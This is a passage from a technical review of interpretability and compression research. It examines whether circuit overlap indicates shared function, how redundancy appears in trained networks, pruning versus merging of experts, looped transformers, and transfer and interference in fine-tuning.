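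This is good evidence of shared function, but the neurons were less separate than an overlap of 0.122 suggests. The researchers excluded examples where switching off the donor's neurons changed the margin by less than 0.05. In every example they counted, therefore, neurons found for months already affected the weekday question. Most of those neurons were missing from the weekday circuit, so the search had evidently left out neurons that matter.

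The advantage also shrank to 0.252 when measured against the average of three controls: a different shift, a starting point half a cycle away, and a random group of neurons of similar size and activity. The two figures imply that the half-cycle and random-group controls restored, on average, only about 0.05 less than the matching donor. The shift seems to have mattered far more than the starting point or the exact choice of neurons.

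Desai and Pendharkar also tried to predict which pairs of circuits would work best. They estimated how each circuit moves a point around the circle, then scored how similar the two circuits' movements were. The correlation between this score and the strength of the repair was 0.031, practically zero. Neuron overlap was not clearly a better or worse predictor. The second model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave only ten usable comparisons, too few to check the result.

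### One mechanism, many circuits

Even a single task can produce circuits that look different. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which a model reads a random series of words, sees the start of the series again and has to supply the next word. They searched for circuits using rare words, common words, words from two frequency bands in between, and a mixture. Three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits, each a set of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks.

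In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.366, and repeated searches within one band, with fresh samples of words, had an average overlap of only 0.385. The low overlap between bands is therefore not good evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently. Connections that appeared in only one band were not specialised either, since they helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own when added to the connections common to all bands. In the four larger models, connections found in most of the bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

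Much of this comes from the search method, which removes a connection if doing so barely changes the output. If two routes carry the same information, the method can remove either one but not both, and small differences between the examples determine which remains. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the rules. The tests could still have missed differences inside a single head or MLP block.

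In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits with little in common. After finding one circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, they searched again with a penalty on every connection in the first. The first circuit had 1,158 connections and the second had 1,289. They shared 96, an overlap of 0.041, while random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one every time.

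Earlier research had found backup heads, which take over when researchers disable the main ones. Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are different because they coexist in the model's normal operation. The experiment doesn't fully establish this. The search adjusted which connections to keep until the network could do the task with about 96% of them off, and the test only required the model to prefer one of two names. The result shows that GPT-2's weights contain several ways to do the task, but the intact model may not rely on all of them.

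### When the difference is real

Differences between circuits sometimes matter. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made variants of four tasks by changing their wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another. In 43 of 136 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did.

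The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that worked both ways, 0.55 for pairs that worked one way and 0.45 for pairs that worked neither way. Overlap therefore did not distinguish the first two groups, and lower overlap was only a weak sign that a pair worked neither way.

Overlap was more informative within one series of variants of a task, in which the model read a list of objects in boxes and had to say what a particular box contained. In Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for neighbouring positions in the list had overlaps of 0.60 to 0.76, while those for the first and eighth positions had an overlap of 0.41. The circuit for the first position preserved 0.93 of the full model's preference for the right answer on questions about that position, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

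A single circuit can also contain two mechanisms. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so neither could replace the other. But when Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit using an equal mixture of both tasks, they found one that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both original circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit could easily mistake it for a shared mechanism.

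### Parts that every task needs

High overlap can be misleading because some parts of a network are useful for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each example, they selected the 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks that mattered most, then defined a task's circuit as the parts selected for at least half of its examples. Circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, compared with about 0.05 for two random selections of 10%.

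Yet these circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Switching off a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. An MLP block has thousands of neurons, so two tasks can need the same block but use different neurons in it. One of the three heads attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, which isn't specific to any task.

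The measured overlap also depended on the method used to find the circuits. For the same tasks, a second way of measuring importance gave circuits that overlapped by only 0.23 with the first method's. This was less than the overlap between circuits that a single method found for two different tasks.

Individual neurons gave nearly the opposite result. Almost every pair of tasks had close to zero neuron overlap, except for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark. Switching off a task's own neurons reduced its accuracy by 29.4 points more than switching off another task's. The 28 neurons that Llama uses for several kinds of addition are therefore much stronger evidence of sharing than a similar overlap between heads or MLP blocks would be.

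Low overlap between neurons is harder to interpret. The neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. If examples of the same task use such different neurons, or if the method identifies them unreliably, two tasks could share a computation and still show almost no overlap.

Tasks can also appear to share reasoning because their answers have the same form. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that heads identified on a symbolic task also had effects on a version in ordinary language. The paper acknowledges that, because both tasks required a yes or no, the heads might help weigh the evidence or only help produce the answer.

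### Heads shared across relations

General-purpose parts can still be worth finding. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) studied a common distraction, in which a model becomes more likely to give Tokyo as the capital of China if the prompt first mentions that Tokyo is the capital of Japan. They tested 19 relations, such as countries and their capitals, objects and their colours, and parts and wholes. For each relation, they looked for the 80 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B whose removal best restored the model's preference for the right answer. They also ran one search on a mixture of all the relations.

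A score of 1 means that removing the heads exactly reversed the effect of the distraction, and a higher score means that removing them overcorrected. The heads from the mixed search scored 1.464 on average, and those found on the relation itself scored 1.404. A single-relation set and the mixed set shared about 33 of their 80 heads, while chance would give about 6. The shared heads make up only about 0.26 of all the distinct heads in the two sets.

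These common heads accounted for most of the effect. The 80 heads that appeared most often in the single-relation searches scored 1.350, while heads that rarely appeared scored 0.082. Related relations also had some heads of their own. Sets found by searching a whole family of relations scored 1.306, and replacing the heads from the mixed search with the next best ones lowered the score only to 0.959.

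In the study, 75 of the 80 heads in the mixed set also appeared in at least one single-relation search. This overlap is less impressive than it sounds, because Llama has 1,024 attention heads and 19 random sets of 80 would together include about 63 of the mixed set's heads on average.

The relations share a tendency to copy from the prompt, not knowledge about capitals or colours. Removing the mixed set barely affected the model's ability to complete ordinary statements of fact. The finding therefore supports a common mechanism for distraction, but provides little evidence about whether the model stores different kinds of fact in the same way.

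If overlap were a reliable measure of shared function, the last column of this table would change steadily from top to bottom:

| Circuits compared | Parts counted | Overlap | Common function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and coloured objects | Heads | 0.78 | Mostly |
| Six different tasks | Heads and MLP blocks | 0.56 | Mainly general-purpose parts |
| Variants where neither circuit works on the other | Connections | 0.45 | Little |
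| Repeated searches on one copying task | Connections | 0.39 | Yes |
| Distraction in one relation and in all | Heads | 0.26 | Mostly |
| Seven cyclic families | Neurons in one block | 0.12 | At least the shift |
| Two circuits for the name task | Connections | 0.04 | Yes |

The disorder is partly due to comparing different kinds of parts. But the two middle rows both count connections, and the pair with the higher overlap shares less function.

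### Dividing the weights instead

Researchers must choose the parts before making any of these counts. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* points out that several heads may perform one function together, and that a single head may contribute to several computations. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find the parts from the weights instead.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat a network's weights as one long vector θ and divide it into components:

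θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Training adjusts the components toward three goals: they should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any given input, and each should be as simple as possible. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in neurons across several layers. One component could contain all the relevant weights, and removing it should affect only inputs that use the fact. The method recovered the known mechanisms in three toy models, including an autoencoder with features in superposition.

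The first requirement makes the approach promising as a measure of sharing. An SAE can describe one shared feature with two entries, one for each domain, as in the earlier example of "large" in English and French. This kind of duplication is harder with weights. Suppose a single weight of 1 serves both months and weekdays. If each domain had its own component of 1, the components would add up to 2 instead of 1. Two components of 0.5 would add up correctly, but both domains would then need both components. A shared mechanism should therefore appear as something both domains need, however the method divides it.

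The original method was too expensive for large networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made it more scalable, and Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended it to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their version divides each weight matrix W into simple pieces:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ.

Each piece is the product of two vectors, and Δ is a remainder that training keeps small. A second network estimates how important each piece is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a piece has importance g, multiplying it by any number between g and 1 should leave the output nearly unchanged. A piece with g = 0 can be removed completely or in part, and a piece with g = 1 has to stay.

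Unlike the 2025 versions, the new method tests for the worst case. It searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most, and training penalises that change. This is a much stricter test than running a circuit with everything else switched off. For example, two unwanted pieces might cancel each other, so that the answer changes if only one is removed but not if both are. In a post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers wrote that their results with this test cast some doubt on the subnetworks that other methods find.

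The pieces in attention layers often spanned several heads, so counting whole heads would have missed their boundaries. Braun and colleagues also found less feature splitting than with transcoders, and they used their understanding of the pieces to change how the model predicts emoticons. The results are encouraging, but Llama 3.1 8B has about 120 times as many parameters as the model they studied.

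The method is also biased towards specialised pieces over shared ones, which matters for measuring sharing. It penalises pieces according to how often they are used, and the penalty grows slightly faster than the frequency. Two pieces that are each important for 5% of tokens therefore get a smaller total penalty than one that is important for 10%. The pieces must add up to the original weights, which limits the bias, but it still applies where the weights can be divided in more than one way.

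## Compression: leftover redundancy and forced weight sharing

Trained networks contain a great deal of redundancy, though much of it doesn't consist of duplicates. Compression research tests for redundancy by deleting or merging parts of trained networks and measuring how much performance drops. If training merged similar patterns thoroughly, a network would have few spare parts, and removing almost any part would hurt its performance.

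### Random subsets of neurons

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023), Nanda, Speicher and colleagues studied networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They trained a linear classifier for a new task using only a random subset of neurons from the last layer before the output. In ResNet-50, a random 20% of the layer's 2,048 neurons was enough to come within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a task with ten kinds of object. Different random subsets did almost equally well, so the useful information was spread over the whole layer.

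The table gives the share of neurons the researchers could discard at random and still keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Pets (37) | CIFAR-100 (100) | Flowers (102) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 384 | 70% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 80% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 90% | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% |

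Some of this redundancy exists only because the task is easy. ResNet-50 needed about 200 neurons for CIFAR-10 but about 1,600 for the flowers dataset.

A layer can also be redundant without containing copies. If twelve neurons each respond to a different mixture of the same three features, almost any three of those neurons are enough to recover the features. ResNet-50 seems closer to this case. Once a random set of neurons included more than about 20% of the layer, it did about as well as the same number of principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. The layer therefore varies mainly in a limited number of directions, and most neurons reflect a little of each. This is compatible with the network having learned every feature only once.

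Redundancy decreased when Nanda and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 with a narrower last layer. With only eight neurons in that layer, the classifier needed nearly all of them. This fits one part of the common claim, that limited capacity prevents redundancy, but a narrow layer could also save space by dropping information instead of merging features.

### Similar layers and backup routes

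Neighbouring layers can also do partly similar work, though with very different weights. *Folding Language Models into Themselves* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured what each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B adds to the residual stream. The additions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for layers 18 apart. But the difference between two neighbours' weights was larger than the weights of either layer and close to full rank, so no small correction could turn one layer into the other.

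Earlier methods exploited this similarity by deleting layers. ShortGPT, for example, removes the layers whose output differs least from their input. Zhang and colleagues point out that the evidence for such methods comes mainly from multiple-choice tests. Layers that seem nearly dispensable on those tests can be essential when the model has to write out its answer. The team deleted 17 layers of Qwen3-4B and retrained the rest on 20 billion tokens to imitate the original. Accuracy fell from 67% to 43% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and from 88% to under 2% on GSM8K, where the model has to write out solutions to school mathematics problems. The shortened model often computed the right value but then repeated itself without stating an answer.

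A small loss after a deletion can also be due to a backup, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 or whatever lets Llama answer some month questions without its 28 addition neurons. A backup is functionally redundant, but it may do so little in the undamaged network that comparing activations would miss it.

### How to merge experts

Mixture-of-experts models are a natural place to look for duplicates. In these models, many smaller networks called experts replace each MLP block, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight per token. All the experts have to stay in memory, so having fewer of them would save memory.

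Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *Prune, Don't Merge*, compared deletion with a merging method called REAM, which works on one layer at a time:

1. Run sample texts through the model. Score each expert by the average size of its output, multiplied by the weight the router gives it, over the tokens it receives.
2. Keep the experts with the highest scores as centres. To remove a quarter of 128 experts, keep 96.
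3. Starting with the highest-scoring centre, add the leftover experts most similar to it until the group has 16 members, then move on to the next centre.
4. Match each member's neurons one to one with the centre's neurons, because the order of neurons within an expert is arbitrary.
5. Average the matched weights, giving experts with higher scores more influence, and delete the leftover experts and their entries in the router.

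In step 3, there are 32 leftover experts and each group has room for 15 of them, so the top two centres take 15 each and the next takes the last two. The most important expert in the layer therefore becomes an average of 16 experts, while 93 others stay as they were.

The rival method, REAP, uses the same scores but deletes the leftover experts. Rasymas and Kvedaras tested both on five tasks from Hostinger, a web-hosting company. Three involved classifying or extracting information, and two involved writing product text or marketing emails. The table shows how much of Qwen3-30B's original score remained.

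| Method | Experts removed | Classification and extraction | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 25% | 101.5% | 93.6% |
| Merging | 25% | 97.7% | 62.5% |
| Deletion | 50% | 99.1% | 70.3% |
| Merging | 50% | 98.2% | 51.8% |

Across two models, deletion was significantly better than merging in 16 of 20 comparisons, and merging was significantly better in two. Most of the loss on the emails came from formatting failures, such as invalid code, broken layouts and text that never ended. Like the shortened Qwen3-4B, the compressed models could still recognise good answers when they could no longer write them reliably.

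### Why averaging experts fails

If two experts were duplicates, averaging them would cost nothing. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, work out the cost when they are not. Let fᵢ and fⱼ be the outputs of two experts and gᵢ and gⱼ the weights the router gives them. Their joint contribution is

gᵢfᵢ + gⱼfⱼ = (gᵢ + gⱼ)(r fᵢ + (1 − r)fⱼ), where r = gᵢ/(gᵢ + gⱼ).

The proportion r changes from token to token, but a merged expert has to use one fixed proportion. The best choice is the average of r, and under simplifying assumptions the remaining error is about

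E[(gᵢ + gⱼ)²] · Var(r) · E‖fᵢ − fⱼ‖².

Suppose r is 0.9 for half the tokens and 0.1 for the rest. Its variance is 0.16, and the merged expert always uses an even mixture that suits neither half. If r were 0.55 for half the tokens and 0.45 for the rest, the variance would be 0.0025 and the error 64 times smaller. The error disappears only if the router always mixes the two experts in the same proportion or the experts compute the same function.

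This formula applies to methods that add the two router weights together. REAM doesn't add them and still lost most of the comparisons, which suggests that the experts themselves are too different to average. Lasby and colleagues found direct evidence of this in Qwen3-30B, where the experts grouped by two merging methods differed much more in their weights than a language model differs from its fine-tuned version. This was true even after one of the methods had matched the experts' neurons. One of these methods worked best when it left most of the important experts alone and put the rest into a few very large groups, which is close to deleting the rest.

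Merging did better than deletion on multiple-choice questions. With half of Qwen3-30B's experts gone, the better merging method scored 54% and deletion 50%, compared with 72% for the full model. But on coding tasks, deletion kept 97% of the original score, while the better merging method kept 71%.

Lasby and colleagues chose which experts to delete by running the model on programming text. When they used general web text instead, coding accuracy collapsed, in several cases to zero. Many of the experts they could safely delete were probably unimportant for code because they served other subjects, so the 97% is not proof that half the experts were duplicates.

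Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found a similar pattern among individual neurons. In six models, they selected the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most on a given kind of text. Two samples from the same domain had 58% to 74% of their selected neurons in common, while samples from different domains had 15% to 24%. About 6% would overlap by chance, so different domains share some important neurons, but most differ. When they deleted a quarter of the neurons, balancing the choice across domains, the models kept 91% to 98% of their average performance.

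### Accuracy lost as more experts go

Models differ in how much they can lose. *DPMA* (Irureta, Imaz and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient descent to choose between three ways of removing an expert: deleting it, averaging its weights into a surviving expert, or absorbing it, which means discarding its weights but sending its tokens to a survivor. The table shows average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score 34%.

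| Model | Full model | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 72.0% | 71.1% | 65.6% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 62.4% | 61.0% | 54.9% | 44.1% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 65.8% | 62.8% | 55.5% | 47.5% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 65.3% | 57.1% | 46.8% | 38.9% |

With a quarter fewer experts, Qwen3-30B lost about 2% of its accuracy above chance, while OLMoE lost more than 25%. *MergeMoE* (2025) also reports a gradual decline as merging removes more experts, and recommends merging a few experts in each of many layers rather than many experts in a few layers.

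At 50% removal, gradient descent selected deletion for 86% of the removed experts in Qwen3-30B but only 8% of those in OLMoE, where it mostly selected absorption. Absorption works if a surviving expert can stand in for the removed one, so it comes closer to finding a functional duplicate than averaging does. In OLMoE, adding averaging to deletion didn't improve accuracy (45.5% against 45.7%, averaged over five levels of compression). Adding absorption instead raised it to 46.3%, and allowing all three methods raised it to 47.4%, though half of OLMoE's experts were still far from redundant.

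Another problem with merging single neurons is that a small error in one layer changes the input to all later layers. *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) addresses this in small networks that classify handwritten digits. It groups and merges the neurons in one layer, runs the data through the merged network, and uses the new activations to group the neurons in the next layer.

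### Why duplicates persist

The simplest explanation is that little in training pushes the network to remove redundant features. Even weight decay adds no extra penalty for exact copies that feed the same outputs in the same proportions.

Nanda and colleagues cite a 1990 argument that redundancy should help networks converge faster. If ten identical neurons feed one output, a single update to their outgoing weights changes the output ten times as much as it would with one neuron. Once the network has learned the task, there is no pressure to remove the other nine.

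Robustness may also explain the redundancy, but the evidence is mixed. Networks trained to resist images designed to fool them had more diffused redundancy than ordinary ones. But Nanda and colleagues found almost no change when they varied dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8, even though dropout switches off random neurons during training and so should force the network to manage without any particular one. They suspect that some redundancy is inevitable in any sufficiently wide layer.

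Longer training may remove some of the redundancy. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that storing weights at lower precision degrades models more when they were trained on more data. This could mean that a model with more to learn makes fuller use of each weight, though not necessarily that it merges features.

It is unclear whether redundancy helps generalisation. The networks trained to resist misleading images were more redundant, and earlier work found that such networks transfer better to new tasks. However, their training differed in ways that could explain both the redundancy and the better transfer. Near-copies also appeared alongside better accuracy in the experiments on stochastic collapse, but they may have been a by-product of ignoring weak patterns. Exact copies cannot improve a trained network's answers, so any benefit would have to come from their effect on training or from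 protection against damage.

Removing redundancy can still do harm that is not visible in average accuracy. When Nanda and colleagues discarded neurons, accuracy fell mainly on a few classes.

### One block in place of several

A designer can also force a network to share weights. The Universal Transformer (2019) applies the same layer repeatedly. ALBERT (2020), a language model, shares weights across its layers and compresses the table that turns tokens into vectors. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* that interest in such designs dropped as models grew, then returned as people looked for ways to save memory. Relaxed Recursive Transformers (2025) converted existing models into looped ones by running half as many layers twice, with a small correction for each pass. Mixture-of-Recursions (2025) varies the number of passes by token.

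The saving is easy to calculate. Each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token every time the model uses it. For a block of 300 million parameters, leaving out the attention between tokens, the numbers are:

| | One block used four times | Four separate blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 300 million | 1.2 billion |
| Operations per token | 2.4 billion | 2.4 billion |

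Looping reduces parameters by three-quarters but saves no computation. It takes four times as much computation as using the same block once.

The method of Zhang and colleagues, called Concertina, applies this idea to a finished model. It replaces each pair of neighbouring layers with a single block that runs twice. On step k, each weight matrix of the block is

Wₖ = W₀ + BₖAₖ,

where W₀ starts as a copy of the first layer's weights. There is no correction on the first step. On the second, BₖAₖ starts as the best approximation of the difference between the two layers that has rank 64. A small gate then adjusts the correction for each token. For a matrix of 2,500 by 2,500, the correction adds 320,000 numbers to 6.25 million, or about 5%.

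The correction is an adapter in the sense used earlier. At 5%, it is far below the limit of half, where merging two copies stops saving parameters. But the two layers' weights differ by a matrix of nearly full rank, so an adapter that reproduced the second layer exactly would be about as large as the layer. The 5% adapter starts as a rough approximation, and the researchers had to retrain every weight on 22 billion tokens.

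After retraining, the folded Qwen3-4B had 57% of the original parameters and kept 84% of the original score on average over eight tests. It kept 90% on GSM8K but only 75% on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions. A folded model scored 72% on GSM8K, while the model with 17 layers deleted, which was about the same size and trained on the same data, scored under 2%. This comparison shows the value of keeping all the steps, but it doesn't show that sharing has no drawbacks, because the folded model did nearly twice as much computation per token. A larger version, with three layers of Qwen3-8B in each block, kept only 58% of the original MMLU-Pro score.

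Layers that were already similar were easier to merge. Among models of the same size and training, those with neighbouring layers merged scored 53.5% on common-sense tests, compared with 52.1% for those with layers 18 apart merged. This gap is modest compared with the drop from the full model, which scored 63.1%.

### Looping from the start: Ouro

Zhu and colleagues trained looped models from scratch on a much larger scale, using 7.7 trillion tokens. Their two Ouro models have 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers and 2.6 billion in 48, and each runs its whole stack four times. They started with eight loops but cut the number to four when training became unstable. Partway through training, they made the larger model by duplicating the smaller one's 24 layers.

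After each loop, a gate gives the probability of stopping there. For each predicted token, training minimises

Σₜ p(t)ℓ(t) − βH(p),

where p(t) is the probability of stopping after loop t, ℓ(t) is the prediction error at that point, and H(p) measures how spread out the probabilities are. Without the last term, the gate would learn to use all four loops every time, since later loops would get most of the training and so keep improving.

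The table compares the Ouro models with ordinary models about three times their size.

| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3-4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |

These results are impressive for the number of parameters, but four passes through the smaller Ouro take more computation than one pass through Qwen3-4B. The models also learned from different data, and late in training Ouro's data included many worked questions and answers. Smaller controlled experiments are therefore better evidence of what looping does.

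To measure how much a model can store, the researchers invented biographies of between 20,000 and 500,000 people, each with five facts such as a birth date and an employer. They trained small models of 1 to 40 million parameters until each person had appeared 1,000 times in training, then calculated how many bits of these facts the models had memorised. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whether they ran their layers once or four times. A model with 10 million parameters therefore stores about 20 million bits either way, while four blocks of that size with separate weights could store about 80 million.

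Looping did help models use what they had stored. In one task, models had to work out nested sums and products, such as (a × b) + c, and give the remainder after division by 23 without writing any steps. The table shows their accuracy on expressions of three lengths.

| Layers stored | Times used | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |
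| 6 | 2 | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 3 | 4 | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 2 | 6 | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 1 | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |

A model that used three layers four times beat one with twelve separate layers, with a quarter of the layer parameters and the same amount of computation. The twelve-layer model could have represented the same solution by having identical weights in each of its four groups of three layers, but its training evidently did not find that solution or an equally good one. This counts against the idea that training merges similar patterns, at least when the patterns belong in different layers. The task especially favours looping, since it consists of the same few operations repeated.

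Looped models also needed fewer examples than unlooped models with the same number of parameters to learn to answer questions that combine three facts, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of A?" Zhu and colleagues suggest that an unlooped model has to learn the same lookup procedure separately at several depths, while a looped model learns it once.

Results from ordinary text support the same conclusion. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) compared looped models with a 24-layer model of 1 billion parameters, all trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped models were worse at predicting text and answering factual questions from memory, but much better on simple tests of pure reasoning, despite having only a fraction of the parameters.

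Controlled tests therefore support the report that looping improves how well a model manipulates knowledge but not how much it stores. So a looped model can replace a larger one on tasks that mostly require repeated steps, but not on tasks that require many separate facts.

### Memory, computation and abstraction

A model with fewer parameters doesn't necessarily use less memory. While generating text, a transformer stores intermediate results for every earlier token, and a model with four loops produces four sets of them. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro could keep only the last loop's set while generating its answer, though it needed all four while processing the prompt. With only the last set, accuracy stayed at about 78.9% on GSM8K but fell from 82.4% to 80.4% on harder mathematics problems. Keeping only the first loop's set reduced GSM8K accuracy to 18.7%.

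Ouro can save computation by stopping early. With an average of 2.5 loops, the smaller model scored about 66% on MMLU, close to its 67% with all four. The saving comes from the gate, since weight sharing alone doesn't reduce the computation in each loop. The same model's MMLU score rose from 41% with one loop to 67% with four, then fell to 64% with eight, twice as many as in most of its training.

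The case for better abstraction is weaker. A looped model can reuse one multiplication rule for the innermost and outermost parts of an expression, but both parts belong to the same task. These experiments measured accuracy and did not compare the models' internal features across domains. Shared weights do not guarantee shared features, because a block receives a different input on each pass and can activate different features. A looped model could also hold separate circuits for film reviews and medical notes in its one block and run both on all four passes.

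## Fine-tuning: does training on one task help or harm another

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing network further on new data, provides a direct test of whether sharing features leads to transfer. Researchers measure a network's performance on task B, fine-tune it on task A and then measure B again.

### Copying layers between networks

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues tested transfer layer by layer. They randomly divided 1,000 classes of photographs into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on A. They then copied its first few layers into a new network, froze them and trained the remaining layers on B. For comparison, they did the same with layers copied from a network trained on B.

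The first two layers from A worked almost perfectly for B. Copying more layers reduced accuracy. In layers 3 to 5, the main reason was that neurons in neighbouring layers had adapted to each other and the new upper layers couldn't relearn the match, which is why the comparison networks lost accuracy there too. Features specific to A caused most of the loss only in layers 6 and 7. Poor transfer therefore doesn't prove that two tasks need different features.

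When the copied layers could keep learning, the networks did 1.6% better on task B, on average, than networks trained only on B. The experiments did not measure how training on B affected performance on task A, which matters for a language model that has to keep its old abilities while it learns a new one.

### More overlap, more loss

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) studied both overlap and performance in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters on six datasets. The tasks were judging whether a review is positive (Yelp and SST-2), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and CoQA), and translating English into French (KDE4 and Tatoeba).

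For each dataset, the researchers looked for the 400 most important connections in the model, using a fast approximation to activation patching. The approximation multiplies the difference between clean and corrupt activations by the answer's sensitivity to that difference. Patching these connections reduced performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections, so the chosen connections mattered more, but not overwhelmingly.

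Pairing each dataset with the four datasets from the other kinds of task gave 24 pairs. Fine-tuning on one dataset nearly always reduced performance on the other. Li and colleagues report that in all four models, the drop tended to be larger when the two datasets shared more of their important connections. If sharing were enough to produce transfer, more overlap should have led to more benefit.

The results they list for individual pairs are less uniform. The correlation between overlap and loss is about 0.55 for Qwen2-0.5B and 0.26 for Llama-3.2-1B, but close to zero for GPT-2 Small and about −0.28 for Llama-2-7B, the largest model. The four pairs with the most overlap in Llama-2-7B all lost less than 5%.

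One could also object that the researchers chose these pairs because the tasks were different. When they paired datasets of the same kind, performance on the other dataset improved in 23 of 24 cases. The results for Qwen2-0.5B on Yelp reviews show how little overlap alone reveals:

| Fine-tuned on | Kind of task | Important connections in common with Yelp | Change on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Film reviews | 35% | +17% |
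| Tatoeba | Translation | 35% | −72% |
| SQuAD | Questions | 34% | −58% |
| KDE4 | Translation | 33% | −68% |
| CoQA | Questions | 29% | −4% |

SST-2 and Tatoeba had practically the same overlap with Yelp, but one helped and the other did serious harm.

The harm could also be much greater in one direction. In Llama-3.2-1B, training on SST-2 reduced performance on Tatoeba by 99%, while training on Tatoeba reduced performance on SST-2 by 29%, although the overlap was similar. A model trained to reply with a single label may stop writing sentences, which would ruin its translations even if it kept the ability to translate.

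The overlap may also consist largely of general-purpose parts, like those shared by the circuits for six different tasks. Changing these parts could harm many abilities at once.

To test whether fine-tuning on one task harms another by changing the parts they share, Li and colleagues froze those parts and fine-tuned the rest of the model. In all nine combinations of model and tasks they tested, using the two models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, performance on the other task was better than after ordinary fine-tuning, by 2% to 84%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it does not establish the cause. Freezing almost any large part of a model limits how much fine-tuning can change it, and they report no comparison with freezing an equal number of random parts.

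### Faster learning and more forgetting

Similar tasks can also interfere with each other. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, gave the same learning problem to 305 people and a matching set of small linear networks. The learners had to remember where six plants grew on a circular map in summer and in winter. A fixed rule linked each plant's two locations, such as the winter one being 120 degrees clockwise from the summer one.

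Task B used six new plants. The rule stayed the same for some learners, changed by 30 degrees for others, and changed by 180 degrees for the rest. All the learners then returned to the plants from task A.

Networks whose rule changed by 30 degrees started task B well, but applied the new rule to the old plants when they returned to task A. Networks whose rule changed by 180 degrees had to learn task B from the beginning, but remembered task A. This is because the hidden activations for the two tasks' plants lay in a single plane when the rule stayed the same or changed by 30 degrees, but in perpendicular planes when it changed by 180 degrees.

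The geometry of the correct answers explains this difference. Each answer has four numbers, two coordinates for each season. If v is a plant's summer position and the rule is a rotation R, the answer is (v, Rv), so all the answers that follow one rule lie in a plane. The angle between the planes for two rules is half the angle between the rotations. When the rules are 30 degrees apart, the planes are 15 degrees apart, so the old plane nearly fits the new task. When the rules are 180 degrees apart, the planes are 90 degrees apart, so the old directions are useless and the network has to learn new ones.

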